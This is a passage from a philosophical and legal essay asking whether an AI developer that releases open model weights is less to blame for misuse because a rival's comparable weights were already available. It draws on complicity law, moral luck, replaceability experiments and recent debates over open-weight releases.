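Between 1984 and 1988 the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and supplied it to Iraq. Saddam Hussein's forces used mustard gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not prove he knew that the attacks were aimed at destroying the Kurdish population, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

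According to Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*, the presiding judge said that van Anraat could not defend himself by arguing that the attacks would have happened without him. This follows from Dutch law on accomplices. Sluiter and Yau explain that the help must have had some effect, such as making the crime easier, but need not have been necessary.

The appeal court nevertheless looked closely at the other suppliers in its 2007 judgment, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) quotes at length. It found that van Anraat had supplied at least 38 per cent of Iraq's thiodiglycol between 1980 and 1988, and held that any British deliveries in those years would not have made his part unimportant. The other suppliers had stopped by the end of 1984, and from 1985 Iraq depended on him completely. The court held against him his decision to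 carry on while others pulled out under international pressure, and raised his sentence to 17 years. The Dutch Supreme Court later took off six months because the proceedings had lasted so long. According to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009), the Supreme Court also treated the fact that he remained sole supplier after the gas attack on Halabja as evidence of intent.

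So the courts rejected the excuse in principle, but van Anraat could not honestly have made it. A developer whose rivals have already published weights is more like the companies that sold to Iraq before 1985, when Iraq had several suppliers. Sluiter and Yau think it is unclear whether van Anraat would have escaped conviction if his deliveries had been less essential. He also knew who his customer was and could have stopped after any shipment, whereas A does not know its users and can't stop supplying them.

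International courts have generally not required an accomplice's help to be indispensable either. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a "substantial effect" on the crime. In its *Tadić* judgment of 1997, it described help as substantial if the crime would probably have gone differently "had not someone acted in the role the accused in fact assumed". The word "someone" makes the comparison one with a case in which nobody filled the role, so B's readiness to fill A's role would not help A. Judges at the International Criminal Court have since disagreed about how much effect the help must have, and some have suggested that it may not need any.

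Having many suppliers also makes it harder to prove whose goods the criminals used. Sluiter and Yau point out that in a chaotic war with several arms dealers, prosecutors may be unable to connect any one dealer's weapons to a particular massacre, and the courts would then have to acquit all the dealers. They suggest that for mass atrocities, it could be enough for complicity that a dealer supplied weapons despite the risk that the buyers would use them for such crimes. If a court applied the same rule to untraceable model weights, every developer of a comparable model might be an accomplice to a single attack, which would be a heavy burden for companies whose weights the attacker never used.

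### Suppliers who serve everybody

Two recent US Supreme Court decisions concern businesses more like A, in that they sold or offered the same thing to huge numbers of people. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. The family argued that the companies had aided and abetted the terrorist group ISIS by knowingly letting it recruit and raise money on their platforms.

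The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in another person's wrong, and the companies had treated ISIS much as they treated everyone else. The family had not alleged that the gunman used their platforms. The Court compared the platforms to mobile phones and email, which criminals also use. But it left open that a business could be liable if it sold a terrorist group goods so dangerous that an attack was foreseeable. It cited a 1943 case about a drug company that had mailed a doctor far more morphine than a lawful practice could need.

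*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) was about goods that are dangerous by design. Mexico sued several American gun companies, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, so Mexico had to show that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales. The Court unanimously held that Mexico had not shown this. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with, and the makers did not become participants by failing to police independent dealers more strictly.

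Neither decision depended on alternative supply. ISIS could presumably have moved to other websites, and the cartels could have bought other brands of gun, but the Court did not need these facts because it found too little participation. The rulings would therefore help a developer equally whether or not it had rivals. A's best defence under American law on aiding and abetting may be that it offered a general-purpose product to the public on equal terms, and that defence does not depend on B.

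That defence has limits. The plaintiffs in both cases complained mainly that the companies had failed to stop misuse, while A's critics object to A's decision to release the weights. A model that could help a novice kill hundreds of people would also be closer to the Court's "dangerous wares" than a social network is, although A would be giving it to the public, not selling it to a known terrorist group. Both rulings concern aiding and abetting, so they don't settle whether A was careless or did wrong in a way the law doesn't punish.

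### Whether responsibility follows control

Many supporters of open weights would say that the courts were right to focus on the people who misuse a product. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, makes this case in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). The developer of a closed model controls nearly everything about it, but open weights divide that control. The developer trains, tests and releases the model, a hosting site distributes it, another company builds it into a product and decides what the product can do, and a user decides how to use it. Buytaert argues that each should answer for the decisions it controls. On this view, the owner of a fraudulent website built on Drupal, rather than the Drupal project, is responsible for the fraud.

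This principle explains why a developer isn't responsible for everything that people do with its model. A product builder that lets a model delete a company's records without human approval has made its own mistake. But the principle doesn't clear A, because A controlled the decision to release. Buytaert accepts this and lists testing and release among the decisions developers should answer for. He also accepts that once a developer has published a model that could greatly help someone cause a catastrophe, real control over it may be lost permanently. A developer that chose to give up control over later use can hardly cite its lack of control as an excuse.

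One of Buytaert's own examples supports this reply. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if the customer later hurts somebody. The bar controls the drinks even though the customer controls the car, and few people would excuse the bar because there was another one next door. The comparison is weaker for a model that A had tested carefully, because the bartender can see that this particular customer is drunk, while A can't see its users.

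Once B has released its weights, A still controls whether its own model is available to attackers, but it may no longer control whether an attack happens. Anyone who thinks responsibility requires control over the outcome will find A's excuse persuasive. This requirement is one of the two assumptions Kutz rejects, because no airman over Dresden could have saved the city. Gardner's account doesn't rely on it either, since the person who lent the burglar the tools could have withheld them but could not have prevented the burglary.

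Buytaert comes closest to the no-difference argument when he discusses government bans. He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than just send people to another supplier. These conditions are reasonable for a government ban but too demanding for the company's own decision, because A does not need clear evidence that its restraint would prevent a catastrophe to hold back.

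## Blame for a harm one could not have prevented

A's claim that it controlled its release but not the attack relies on a principle most people accept in everyday life, that nobody is to blame for something they could not have avoided. Swenson (2019) states it more exactly in *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*: a person is morally responsible for something only if she could have acted so that it would not have happened, or at least might not have.

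Swenson supports this with an example. John sees a child drowning off a beach. He thinks he could easily save the child but is too lazy to try, and the child drowns. John doesn't know that there are sharks in the water, which would have killed him before he could save the child. He behaved disgracefully, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for the child's death, because nothing he could have done would have prevented it. If B's weights are like the sharks, A is not responsible for the attack, however carelessly A behaved.

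### The chip in the voter's brain

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged principles of this kind with an example that philosophers have adapted ever since. In Swenson's version, Black wants Jones to vote for a particular presidential candidate, so he secretly implants a chip in Jones's brain that lets him control what Jones does in the voting booth. Black would rather not interfere, so he will use the chip only if Jones shows some sign of choosing another candidate. Jones shows no such sign and votes for Black's candidate for his own reasons, so Black never uses the chip.

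Jones could not have avoided voting for that candidate, yet he seems as responsible for his vote as any other voter. The chip guaranteed the vote but did nothing to bring it about. If Black had never implanted it, Jones would have reasoned and voted the same way. Suppose the candidate had promised to persecute a minority, so that voting for him was wrong. Jones could hardly defend himself by mentioning a chip that he didn't know about and that never affected him. The example suggests that an unused backup can make something inevitable without removing anybody's blame for it. If B's unused weights are like the chip, they would not remove A's blame either.

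The chip left Jones unable to vote for anyone else, but A could have kept its weights private, even though it could not have prevented the attack. A's critics can therefore blame A for the release without Frankfurt's argument, but they need it, or something like it, to blame A for the deaths.

The cases also differ in a way that favors A. The chip can be ignored because it had no effect on how Jones voted, but if A released its weights only because B's were already out, B's release did affect A's decision. Frankfurt's reasoning therefore has little bearing on a developer that was waiting for B to release first.

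Another of Swenson's examples is closer to A's case. Alissa throws a rock and breaks a window. If she hadn't, Emily would have broken it, though Alissa doesn't know this and could not have stopped her. Alissa was free not to break the window herself, just as A was free not to release its weights. Most people would still say she is responsible for the broken window, even though it would have been broken anyway.

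One could explain why Alissa is responsible and John is not by dropping the avoidability principle and looking at what each of them caused. Alissa's rock broke the window, whereas John's laziness arguably did not cause the child to drown, since a rescue attempt would have failed. On this explanation, A is in Alissa's position if the misuser ran A's weights, and the attack's inevitability doesn't excuse A. Swenson wants to keep the principle, so he needs another explanation of why people blame Alissa.

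### How much blame, and for what

Swenson's account comes from the debate about moral luck, or whether things outside our control can affect how much we are to blame. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman imagined two gunmen. George shoots at Henry and kills him. Georg shoots at Henrik in the same circumstances and frame of mind, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet and Henrik is unharmed. It seems unfair to blame George more than Georg when only the bird made the outcomes different, but George is to blame for a death and Georg isn't.

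Zimmerman and the philosopher John Martin Fischer accept both judgements. They distinguish how much blame a person deserves from what the person deserves it for, which Zimmerman calls the degree and the scope of responsibility. The bird reduced the scope of Georg's blame but not the degree. As Swenson puts it, if each man deserves ten units of blame, we may assign all of George's to the killing or divide them between the killing and the attempt, but he still deserves only ten.

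Swenson thinks that people who blame Alissa for the broken window are confusing how much she is to blame with what she is to blame for. They are right that she deserves as much blame as if Emily had stayed at home, but they wrongly conclude that she must be to blame for all the same things. In Swenson's view, Alissa is not to blame for the window's being broken, because she could not have prevented it. She is responsible for throwing the rock and for *causing* the window to break, since she could have avoided both. Similarly, Jones could not have avoided voting for the candidate, but he could have avoided doing so on his own, without Black's interference.

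If we apply this to A, the scope of its responsibility depends on what B had done and whose weights the misuser ran:

| Case | What A could have avoided |
|---|---|
| Already-available | Releasing the weights and causing the attack, but not the attack itself |
| Would-follow | All of these, unless the same attack was bound to follow B's release |
| Both-used | Releasing the weights and contributing to the attack, but not the attack itself |
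| Not-used | Only releasing the weights |

The degree of A's blame is the same in every row, provided that A believed and intended the same things. This is hard to accept when the misuser didn't use A's weights, because A would deserve as much blame as if the misuser had killed hundreds of people with them. Swenson admits that some people feel George deserves more blame than Georg. He suggests that they may be taking George's success as a sign of worse intentions, even though the example rules this out. Anyone who still thinks that results matter in themselves will reject the view, and will probably blame A more when the misuser used A's weights.

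Even if luck doesn't affect how much blame people deserve, it can affect who should pay for the damage. Suppose Neal and Chris both recklessly fire rockets into the air. Neal's burns your house down and Chris's lands harmlessly. They are equally to blame, but if only one of them can be made to compensate you, it should be Neal. Swenson tentatively suggests that luck may decide who bears the cost of the house because somebody has to. Blame is different because it gives a reason to make someone suffer when nobody needs to. He also thinks compensation depends on responsibility for *causing* the damage. Alissa therefore owes the full price of the window even though Emily would have broken it, and A would owe the victims full compensation in the already-available case.

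Swenson defends the principle that A relies on, but it helps A very little. A can truthfully say that it isn't responsible for the fact that these people died, but it is still responsible for causing their deaths and deserves no less blame. The victims' families may find that distinction absurd, which is one reason to prefer the simpler explanation in terms of causes. Neither explanation reduces A's blame merely because the attack was inevitable.

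### What A believed when it decided

John, Jones and Alissa did not know that there was a back-up. If John had seen the sharks, staying out of the water would have been sensible and nobody would blame him. Alissa's case is less clear. Knowing that Emily was about to break the window would seem to give her a partial excuse at most. She could say that she didn't expect to leave its owner any worse off, but she would still have chosen to break somebody's window when she could have walked past it.

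Swenson compares John with Jane, who ignores a drowning child when there are no sharks around. He judges that they deserve equal blame because both thought they could save the child. If that is right, A's blame depends on what it believed when it decided to release the weights. Suppose three developers each published dangerous weights after a rival had published comparable ones, and in each case a misuser chose the developer's weights over the rival's.

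The first developer downloaded the rival's weights, tested them on the tasks a misuser would need help with, and found them as useful as its own. It released its weights because it expected honest users to benefit and saw no additional danger. This developer has a better excuse than Alissa would have because, unlike her, it had a good reason to act. Critics could still ask whether the tests influenced the decision. If the developer had already set a launch date and would have kept to it whatever the tests showed, the rival's weights made no difference to its decision, just as the chip made no difference to Jones's. The developer could answer these critics better if it had promised in writing, before the tests, to withhold its weights if the rival's proved weaker.

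The second developer saw that the rival's model had similar scores on general benchmarks and assumed that it would be just as useful to an attacker. The assumption was true, but only by luck. Another company might make the same assumption on the same evidence about a rival whose weights turn out to be useless for an attack. Both companies took the same risk with other people's lives, so on Zimmerman and Fischer's view they are equally to blame, although only the unlucky one could have prevented any deaths. Both could easily have checked, since anyone can download open weights. As with complicity, ignorance doesn't excuse people who should have found out. In the would-follow case, we can only ask how good the developer's grounds for its forecast were.

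The third developer published its weights even though it believed they were the most dangerous anyone could download. It learned about the rival's weights only after the attack. Like John, it was willing to let people die when it believed it could save them. Perhaps the attack would have happened anyway, but if this developer mentions the rival in its defence, that is like Georg mentioning the bird.

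A careful investigation can also reach the wrong answer. Suppose the first developer's tests missed a defect that made the rival's weights fail at a crucial step. The attack would then not have happened without the first developer's release, while the third developer's release made no such difference. Yet the third developer still seems more to blame. If so, A's blame depends less on whether the harm was really inevitable than on whether A had good reason to think it was.

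After an attack, a company has an interest in saying that it had considered its rivals, so documents written before the release are better evidence than anything its executives say later. If the safety team compared the models but the executives who decided to release the weights never read the results, the comparison doesn't excuse those executives.

### How people judge someone who could have been replaced

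Psychologists have tested whether people hold someone less responsible when another person could have taken their place. Wu and Gerstenberg asked participants about an imaginary village where it takes a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to build a ship. In every scene, one of each had helped and the ship was finished. The scenes differed in how many other craftspeople of each kind could have stepped in. Participants rated how responsible each helper was for the ship, from 0 to 100. Other participants rated the gears of a machine that had spare gears.

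Wu and Gerstenberg define replaceability as the chance that at least one replacement would have been available. If pᵢ is the chance that replacement i would have been available, then:

replaceability = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means to multiply the terms, which gives the chance that no replacement would have been available. With three other carpenters who each had a 25 per cent chance of being free, replaceability is 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58. If each had a 75 per cent chance, it is about 0.98. Their model predicts that a helper's responsibility falls as replaceability rises. For A, each pᵢ would be the chance that the misuser could have succeeded with a particular rival's weights.

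The first experiment had 100 participants, half of whom judged people and half gears. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.99 for people and 0.96 for gears. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because each helper had only zero to three possible replacements and Wu and Gerstenberg chose the value of p that best fitted the answers. They also acknowledge that simpler theories predict the same pattern, including one in which responsibility shrinks as the group gets bigger.

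The effect on people's ratings was fairly modest. The fitted model gives about 88 points to a helper whom nobody could have replaced and about 60 to one who would certainly have been replaced. For 18 of the 50 participants who judged people, a model in which all the helpers were equally responsible fitted the ratings better. One participant explained that the ship needed all three professions, so each had an equal part "regardless of how many people were available". This reasoning is close to Tiefensee's view that extra drivers don't reduce the responsibility of the existing ones.

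A second experiment tested whether people cared only about the number of replacements by making some replacements busy and so less likely to help. Participants gave craftspeople with four readily available replacements an average rating of about 63, compared with about 70 when all four were busy. The gap was small, but it suggests that participants considered whether somebody would really have stepped in. A could not reduce its responsibility in their eyes just by listing rival models that the misuser could not run.

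A third experiment varied how likely the actual helper had been to help. One existing theory implies, oddly, that a determined killer is less responsible than a hesitant one, because it is harder to imagine the determined killer holding back. Participants' ratings went against this theory: they held gears more responsible when the gears had been likely to work, and their ratings of people showed no clear pattern. These results don't suggest that people would hold a developer less responsible because it was always going to publish.

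All of these experiments were about successes, with every ship built and every machine working. Wu and Gerstenberg predict that people would likewise blame someone less for a harm if another person would probably have done the same thing, but they didn't test this. They also mention earlier research in which people's blame for bad acts was more extreme than their praise for good ones, so the size of the effect could well be different for harms.

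The ratings also probably did not measure blame. People don't blame gears, yet participants lowered their ratings of replaceable gears at least as much as their ratings of replaceable people. They were probably judging how important each part was to the result, which is what Wu and Gerstenberg set out to study. A juror could agree that A's weights were less important to the attack because B's were available, and still blame A just as much for the release.

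### What people do when they can be replaced

Economists have studied whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that someone else would do the same. The best-known experiment, which Armin Falk and Nora Szech published in 2013, used real mice. Some participants chose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life, and 46 per cent took the money. Others bargained in pairs, as a buyer and a seller, over how to divide €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72 per cent of the sellers were willing at least once to accept €10 or less. In a larger market, which the Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm* describes as having nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was 76 per cent.

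The University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), connects such behaviour to the excuse "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." But the results give this explanation little support. Neither trader in the two-person market was replaceable, because either could save the mouse by refusing to deal, yet most of the increase had already occurred there. Adding competitors raised the figure by only four percentage points.

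Other economists disputed the broader claim that markets erode moral values. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the results should be interpreted in exactly the opposite way. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the original study had compared a single decision made alone with ten rounds of trading. They varied the two things separately. Instead of killing a mouse, participants who took the money cancelled a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's operation. These were the shares of people willing to accept 10 francs or less:

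| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two-person market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bartling and colleagues reproduced the original gap, 41.2 against 74.5 per cent, but the market explained hardly any of it. People were more likely to give in at least once if they had ten opportunities. This undermines the claim about markets. However, either trader could block the deal, as in the original two-person market, so the experiment did not test the excuse that somebody else would have traded.

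Falk, Neuber and Szech tested that excuse more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019). They put 128 people into groups of eight, and each person chose privately between €10 and nothing. If even one member of a group took the money, eight mice died. 58.6 per cent of them took it, compared with 46.0 per cent of the 124 people who decided alone about a single mouse. People who thought their own choice was less likely to decide the outcome were more likely to take the money. About 18 per cent of those who were certain their choice would make no difference still refused it.

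The results were similar when the money came out of a donation to a charity for children with cancer. The selfish share was 39.7 per cent among people who decided alone and 58.3 per cent in groups. In another version, group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. Of the 153 people who knew that somebody had already destroyed the donation, only eight turned down the €10. But their choice could no longer cause harm, so they resemble A in the not-used case more than A in the already-available case, where the misuser runs A's weights.

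Falk and colleagues found that participants greatly overestimated the chance that their choice would decide the outcome, even though exaggerating how replaceable they were would have made the selfish choice easier to defend. 87 observers with nothing to gain from the choice made similar estimates. This is mildly reassuring about individuals with €10 at stake, but it would be rash to expect the same of a company that has billions at stake and relies on its own staff to estimate what rivals will do.

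Researchers disagree about whether disapproval stops people from using the excuse that someone else would have caused the harm anyway. Bartling and Özdemir reported in 2017 that a norm against the selfish act did stop them. In the 2023 version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, they say more cautiously that their data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse's use.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that people used the excuse that others would cause a harm anyway, even when they thought causing it was inappropriate. Five buyers and five sellers traded with each other, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market each person could trade only once, so each refusal reduced the number of possible trades. In another, each person could supply or buy everything, so somebody else could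 make any trade that a person refused. In the first market 16 per cent of participants tried to make the trades with tiny profits, compared with 83 per cent in the second, although participants thought trading was about equally inappropriate in both. In a further test, traders who saw figures from a busy earlier session expected more competition and traded more themselves.

Simply hearing the excuse may also affect people. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, surveyed 2,414 people in Germany, who chose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as a flight from Munich to Paris or a more expensive train. The researchers carried out one choice for a randomly chosen fifth of participants, as a payment to them or a donation to cut emissions. Some participants read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat if they didn't.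 According to preliminary results, statements like this made people choose the high-emission option more often, especially for travel and clothing, and changed how socially acceptable they thought such choices were.

None of this can settle whether the excuse is good. If a person's choice really makes no difference to whether the mice die, a consequentialist will say that taking the €10 is fine, and Gardner would say that the person still has to answer for it. The percentages are compatible with both views because they measure what participants chose, not whether they reasoned well.

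The experiments are more useful for checking what philosophers assume about ordinary judgement. Swenson and his opponents both start from what seems true of Alissa and Jones, and Wu and Gerstenberg's results suggest that people may disagree about such cases far more than the philosophers' confidence implies. Falk and colleagues describe most of their participants as consequentialists because they responded to the chance of making a difference. Ziegler and colleagues' findings cast doubt on that description. A sincere consequentialist who thought that an unneeded trade did no harm should have found it more acceptable in the market where others could make it instead. (The traders were guessing how other participants would rate it, though, so some may have privately thought it harmless.)

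Some people who could use this excuse reject it. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, who helped to hide Enron's losses as its chief financial officer and later went to prison. Fastow said that if he had refused, Enron would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it".

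## Releasing because a rival's model would be worse

Fastow could at most have said that another finance chief would have done the same thing. People in harmful jobs sometimes go further and say that whoever replaced them would have done something worse. A makes a similar claim if it says that B's weights are more dangerous and that it published its own to give people a better alternative.

Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification, meaning that the act does some harm but less than would otherwise happen. It is not an excuse, because A does not admit to doing wrong. It also goes further than the no-difference argument, which shows at best that the release left nobody worse off. If the justification succeeds, A had a positive reason to publish and might even have been wrong to hold back. It can also pass Gardner's test for the arms dealer, but only if A published in order to keep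 people from misusing B's weights.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973, Bernard Williams published another example alongside his case of the traveller and the twenty prisoners. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but he is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to work instead, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone without scruples who would pursue the research with more zeal. George's refusal would therefore apparently make things worse, whereas Glover's weapons scientist could say only that refusing would change nothing.

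A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce overall, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong and that utilitarians reached it too easily.

Williams's objection concerns integrity. On the utilitarian view, if George refuses, he is responsible for the extra weapons research, since he could have prevented it. Williams called this negative responsibility and thought it left out the important fact that the other chemist would do the research. People are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and George's opposition to these weapons may be part of what his life is about. Williams found it absurd to expect someone to set aside such a commitment because of what another person plans to do.

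The bluntest reply is Glover's complaint about keeping one's hands clean. Williams answered that this charge works only on someone who already sees his convictions as feelings to weigh against everybody else's. In *The alienation objection*, Chappell (2023) explores two gentler defences of utilitarianism, which are to recommend that people act from motives that aren't explicitly utilitarian, or to treat concrete concerns as part of a broader utilitarian motive. If George hates chemical weapons because he cares about their victims, his hatred gives him a reason to do whatever protects those victims best, which may be to take the job.

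The integrity objection is weaker for a company, which has no life to build around a cause. But an engineer who joined A to keep dangerous models out of circulation may be in George's position when the executives decide to publish. Williams also didn't think integrity always takes priority. He thought the traveller should probably shoot one prisoner to save the other nineteen, where the benefit is large and nearly certain. A developer that compares itself with the traveller needs similar grounds for believing its release saves anybody.

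### Doing less harm than one's replacement

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill works out when it is better to take a harmful job than to leave it to somebody else. He begins with good jobs. Suppose a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine. Taking the job then saves only one additional life a week.

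The same subtraction can count in favour of taking a harmful job. Sophie could become a petrochemical engineer and give away much of her salary. If she turns the job down, somebody who cares less about the climate will take it and probably cause at least as many emissions. MacAskill thinks the people worst hit by climate change would all ask Sophie to take the job if they understood this.

That reasoning works because the same people suffer either way. MacAskill also considers a trader whose speculation on wheat makes food prices less stable for the world's poor. Her replacement would have made different trades and hurt different people, so some of her victims would have been better off without her. MacAskill thinks she may still be right to take the job if she does less harm than her replacement would, just as it can be right to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one.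 If she does as much harm or more, she needs a much larger benefit to justify it. He compares this to bombing an ammunition factory to end a war early, and says it would not seem right to kill 100 civilians that way to save 101 others.

A is more like the trader than like Sophie, since an attack with B's weights might have had different victims. A has to show that its release reduces the harm overall.

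MacAskill also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels hated working at a capitalist firm but did so to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity by taking the job than he would have by refusing it. Both are good counterexamples to the claim that people must never work for an organisation they think immoral. But Schindler and Engels are admirable mainly for what they did with the money. Few people would call Schindler a hero if he had run the factories slightly less efficiently than another manager and kept the profits, and a developer that earns money from a slightly safer model is closer to that case.

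Even for jobs, comparing a person only with their immediate replacement is too simple. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that one person's choice sets off a chain of replacements. If George takes the post, the zealous chemist may go to another weapons laboratory and replace someone milder there. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill and Todd founded, later played the argument down in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). It warned that, without a much more detailed analysis, nobody should be confident that a job has little impact because someone else would do it. Similarly, if developer A's model takes customers from developer B, B may publish a cheaper or less guarded model to win them back.

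### Why publishing weights is not like taking a job

A needs three things to be true before it can justify its release by pointing to a worse rival:

- B has published its weights, or really would have.
- A's weights are less dangerous than B's.
- A's release displaces B's instead of adding to it.

If B's weights are already available, A can confirm the release by downloading them. Showing that its own weights are less dangerous is harder. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company gave the model additional safety training because of the special risks of open weights, and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. A would also have to compare its weights with B's after somebody had tried to remove the safeguards from both. Filtered training data, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents as a tamper-resistant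 safeguard, is therefore better evidence than a model's refusals. Being safer than a reckless rival is also a low standard, which is a weakness in any promise like OpenAI's to stay "more protective" than its competitors.

The argument is weakest in assuming that A's model would displace B's. George can keep the zealous chemist out by taking the job because the laboratory has only one post. But B's weights stay online after A publishes, and people can copy both models without limit. A safer model may attract most ordinary users while a misuser still picks whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

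Suppose ten people try to misuse B's weights and each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. We should expect one successful attack. Suppose also that A's weights are better guarded and would give each person a 6 per cent chance.

| What happens when A publishes | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|
| B's weights disappear and all ten people use A's | 0.6 |
| Both models are out and all ten use B's | 1 |
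| Both are out and four of the ten use A's | 0.84 |
| The same, and three new people try A's | 1.02 |

Only the top row resembles George's case. Once both models are out, A's release helps only if some misusers choose the safer model, perhaps because it is better known. Three newcomers are then enough to cancel the gain, and they might appear because A's model runs on cheaper machines. The argument is therefore more persuasive about careless misusers than about determined ones, who will compare the models before choosing.

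Some evidence suggests that ordinary users do switch. Nathan Lambert, who tracks the use of open models, reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that Western models get far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. But Muse Spark Open performs worse than the best Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Its licence also requires companies with revenue above 20 million dollars a month to negotiate separately with Meta before they deploy it, which Lambert thinks could limit the model's use. Misusers will ignore the licence, so it mainly discourages the honest users Meta hopes to win from Chinese developers.

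New open models have also attracted new use, not just users of other models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 339 million total downloads of leading open models by March 2025 and 2.04 billion a year later. Chinese models took the lead during that year, yet American models still gained about 546 million downloads, three times their previous total. Automated systems inflate these figures, and a download isn't a user. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) traced 57 per cent of the models it found with safeguards removed to Western developers and 38 per cent to Chinese ones, and concluded that the growing Chinese share reflected availability rather than preference. People who remove safeguards seem to use whatever is popular, so a successful Western release probably gives them one more model to alter.

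### Zuckerberg's case for open American models

On 10 August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended open models at length in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*. Meta released a family of small open models alongside the essay and promised to publish the weights of a larger one (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Muse Spark Open followed in October.

Zuckerberg's main argument is that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because this would concentrate power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even with a bad case, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with a superhuman ability to find software flaws could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that ability,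 it would help people repair their systems.

This argument doesn't require A's model to displace B's, because it treats additional models as good. But it is still weaker if B's weights have already given everyone comparable power, because A's release would then spread that power only a little further.

The lawyer example is also a poor guide to biological attacks. A lawsuit has a judge and lets each side's lawyer answer the other, but a pandemic can kill people before anyone has developed a vaccine, even if many of them have access to a capable model. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power, that governments can control dangerous materials more easily than knowledge, and that such attacks have been rare although people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades. He says "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge.

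The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explains how this would work for an engineered pandemic, where there may be no second chance. Adjusting is especially hard with open weights because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, a developer cannot make sure that users install a corrected version.

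The blogger Scott Alexander gives a better defence of waiting in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably be small, and governments would then panic and ban open weights. He admits that this sounds callous. He also admits that there might be no small warning attack, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast. A ban would also leave existing copies in circulation. Alexander is explaining why he won't campaign for a ban now, which is easier to defend than publishing the weights that the first attacker uses.

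Zuckerberg's other argument is closer to George's case. He wants the leading AI systems to reflect democratic values, and American open models to be the best in the world so that people choose them over Chinese ones. If the worry is that millions of people will depend on models shaped by a rival government, getting ordinary users to switch is enough, and Lambert's evidence suggests that many would. But that would not be enough to prevent misuse, because Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models, so anyone who preferred the Chinese weights could still get them.

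Newton also complains that the essay's proposals match Meta's commercial interests, for example by protecting the practice of training one model on another's outputs. This gives critics a reason to doubt that Meta publishes to prevent something worse, though it doesn't refute the proposals. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Fortune (2026), rejects the choice between Meta's path and its rivals'. He wants governments to help pause advanced AI development and to favour tools that people can control. Williams conceded that examples like George's artificially restrict the options, and a developer that considers only its own release and a worse one does the same. A company can also support a pause and keep its weights private, even though it can't impose a pause alone.

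### Greenblatt's trade-off between misuse and larger risks

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a lesser-evil argument in 2025 that doesn't depend on a worse rival. It concerns open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had these abilities. Most of the deaths would come from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1 per cent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. (A chance of exactly 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 deaths a year, so the estimate depends on a higher chance or on deadlier pandemics.)

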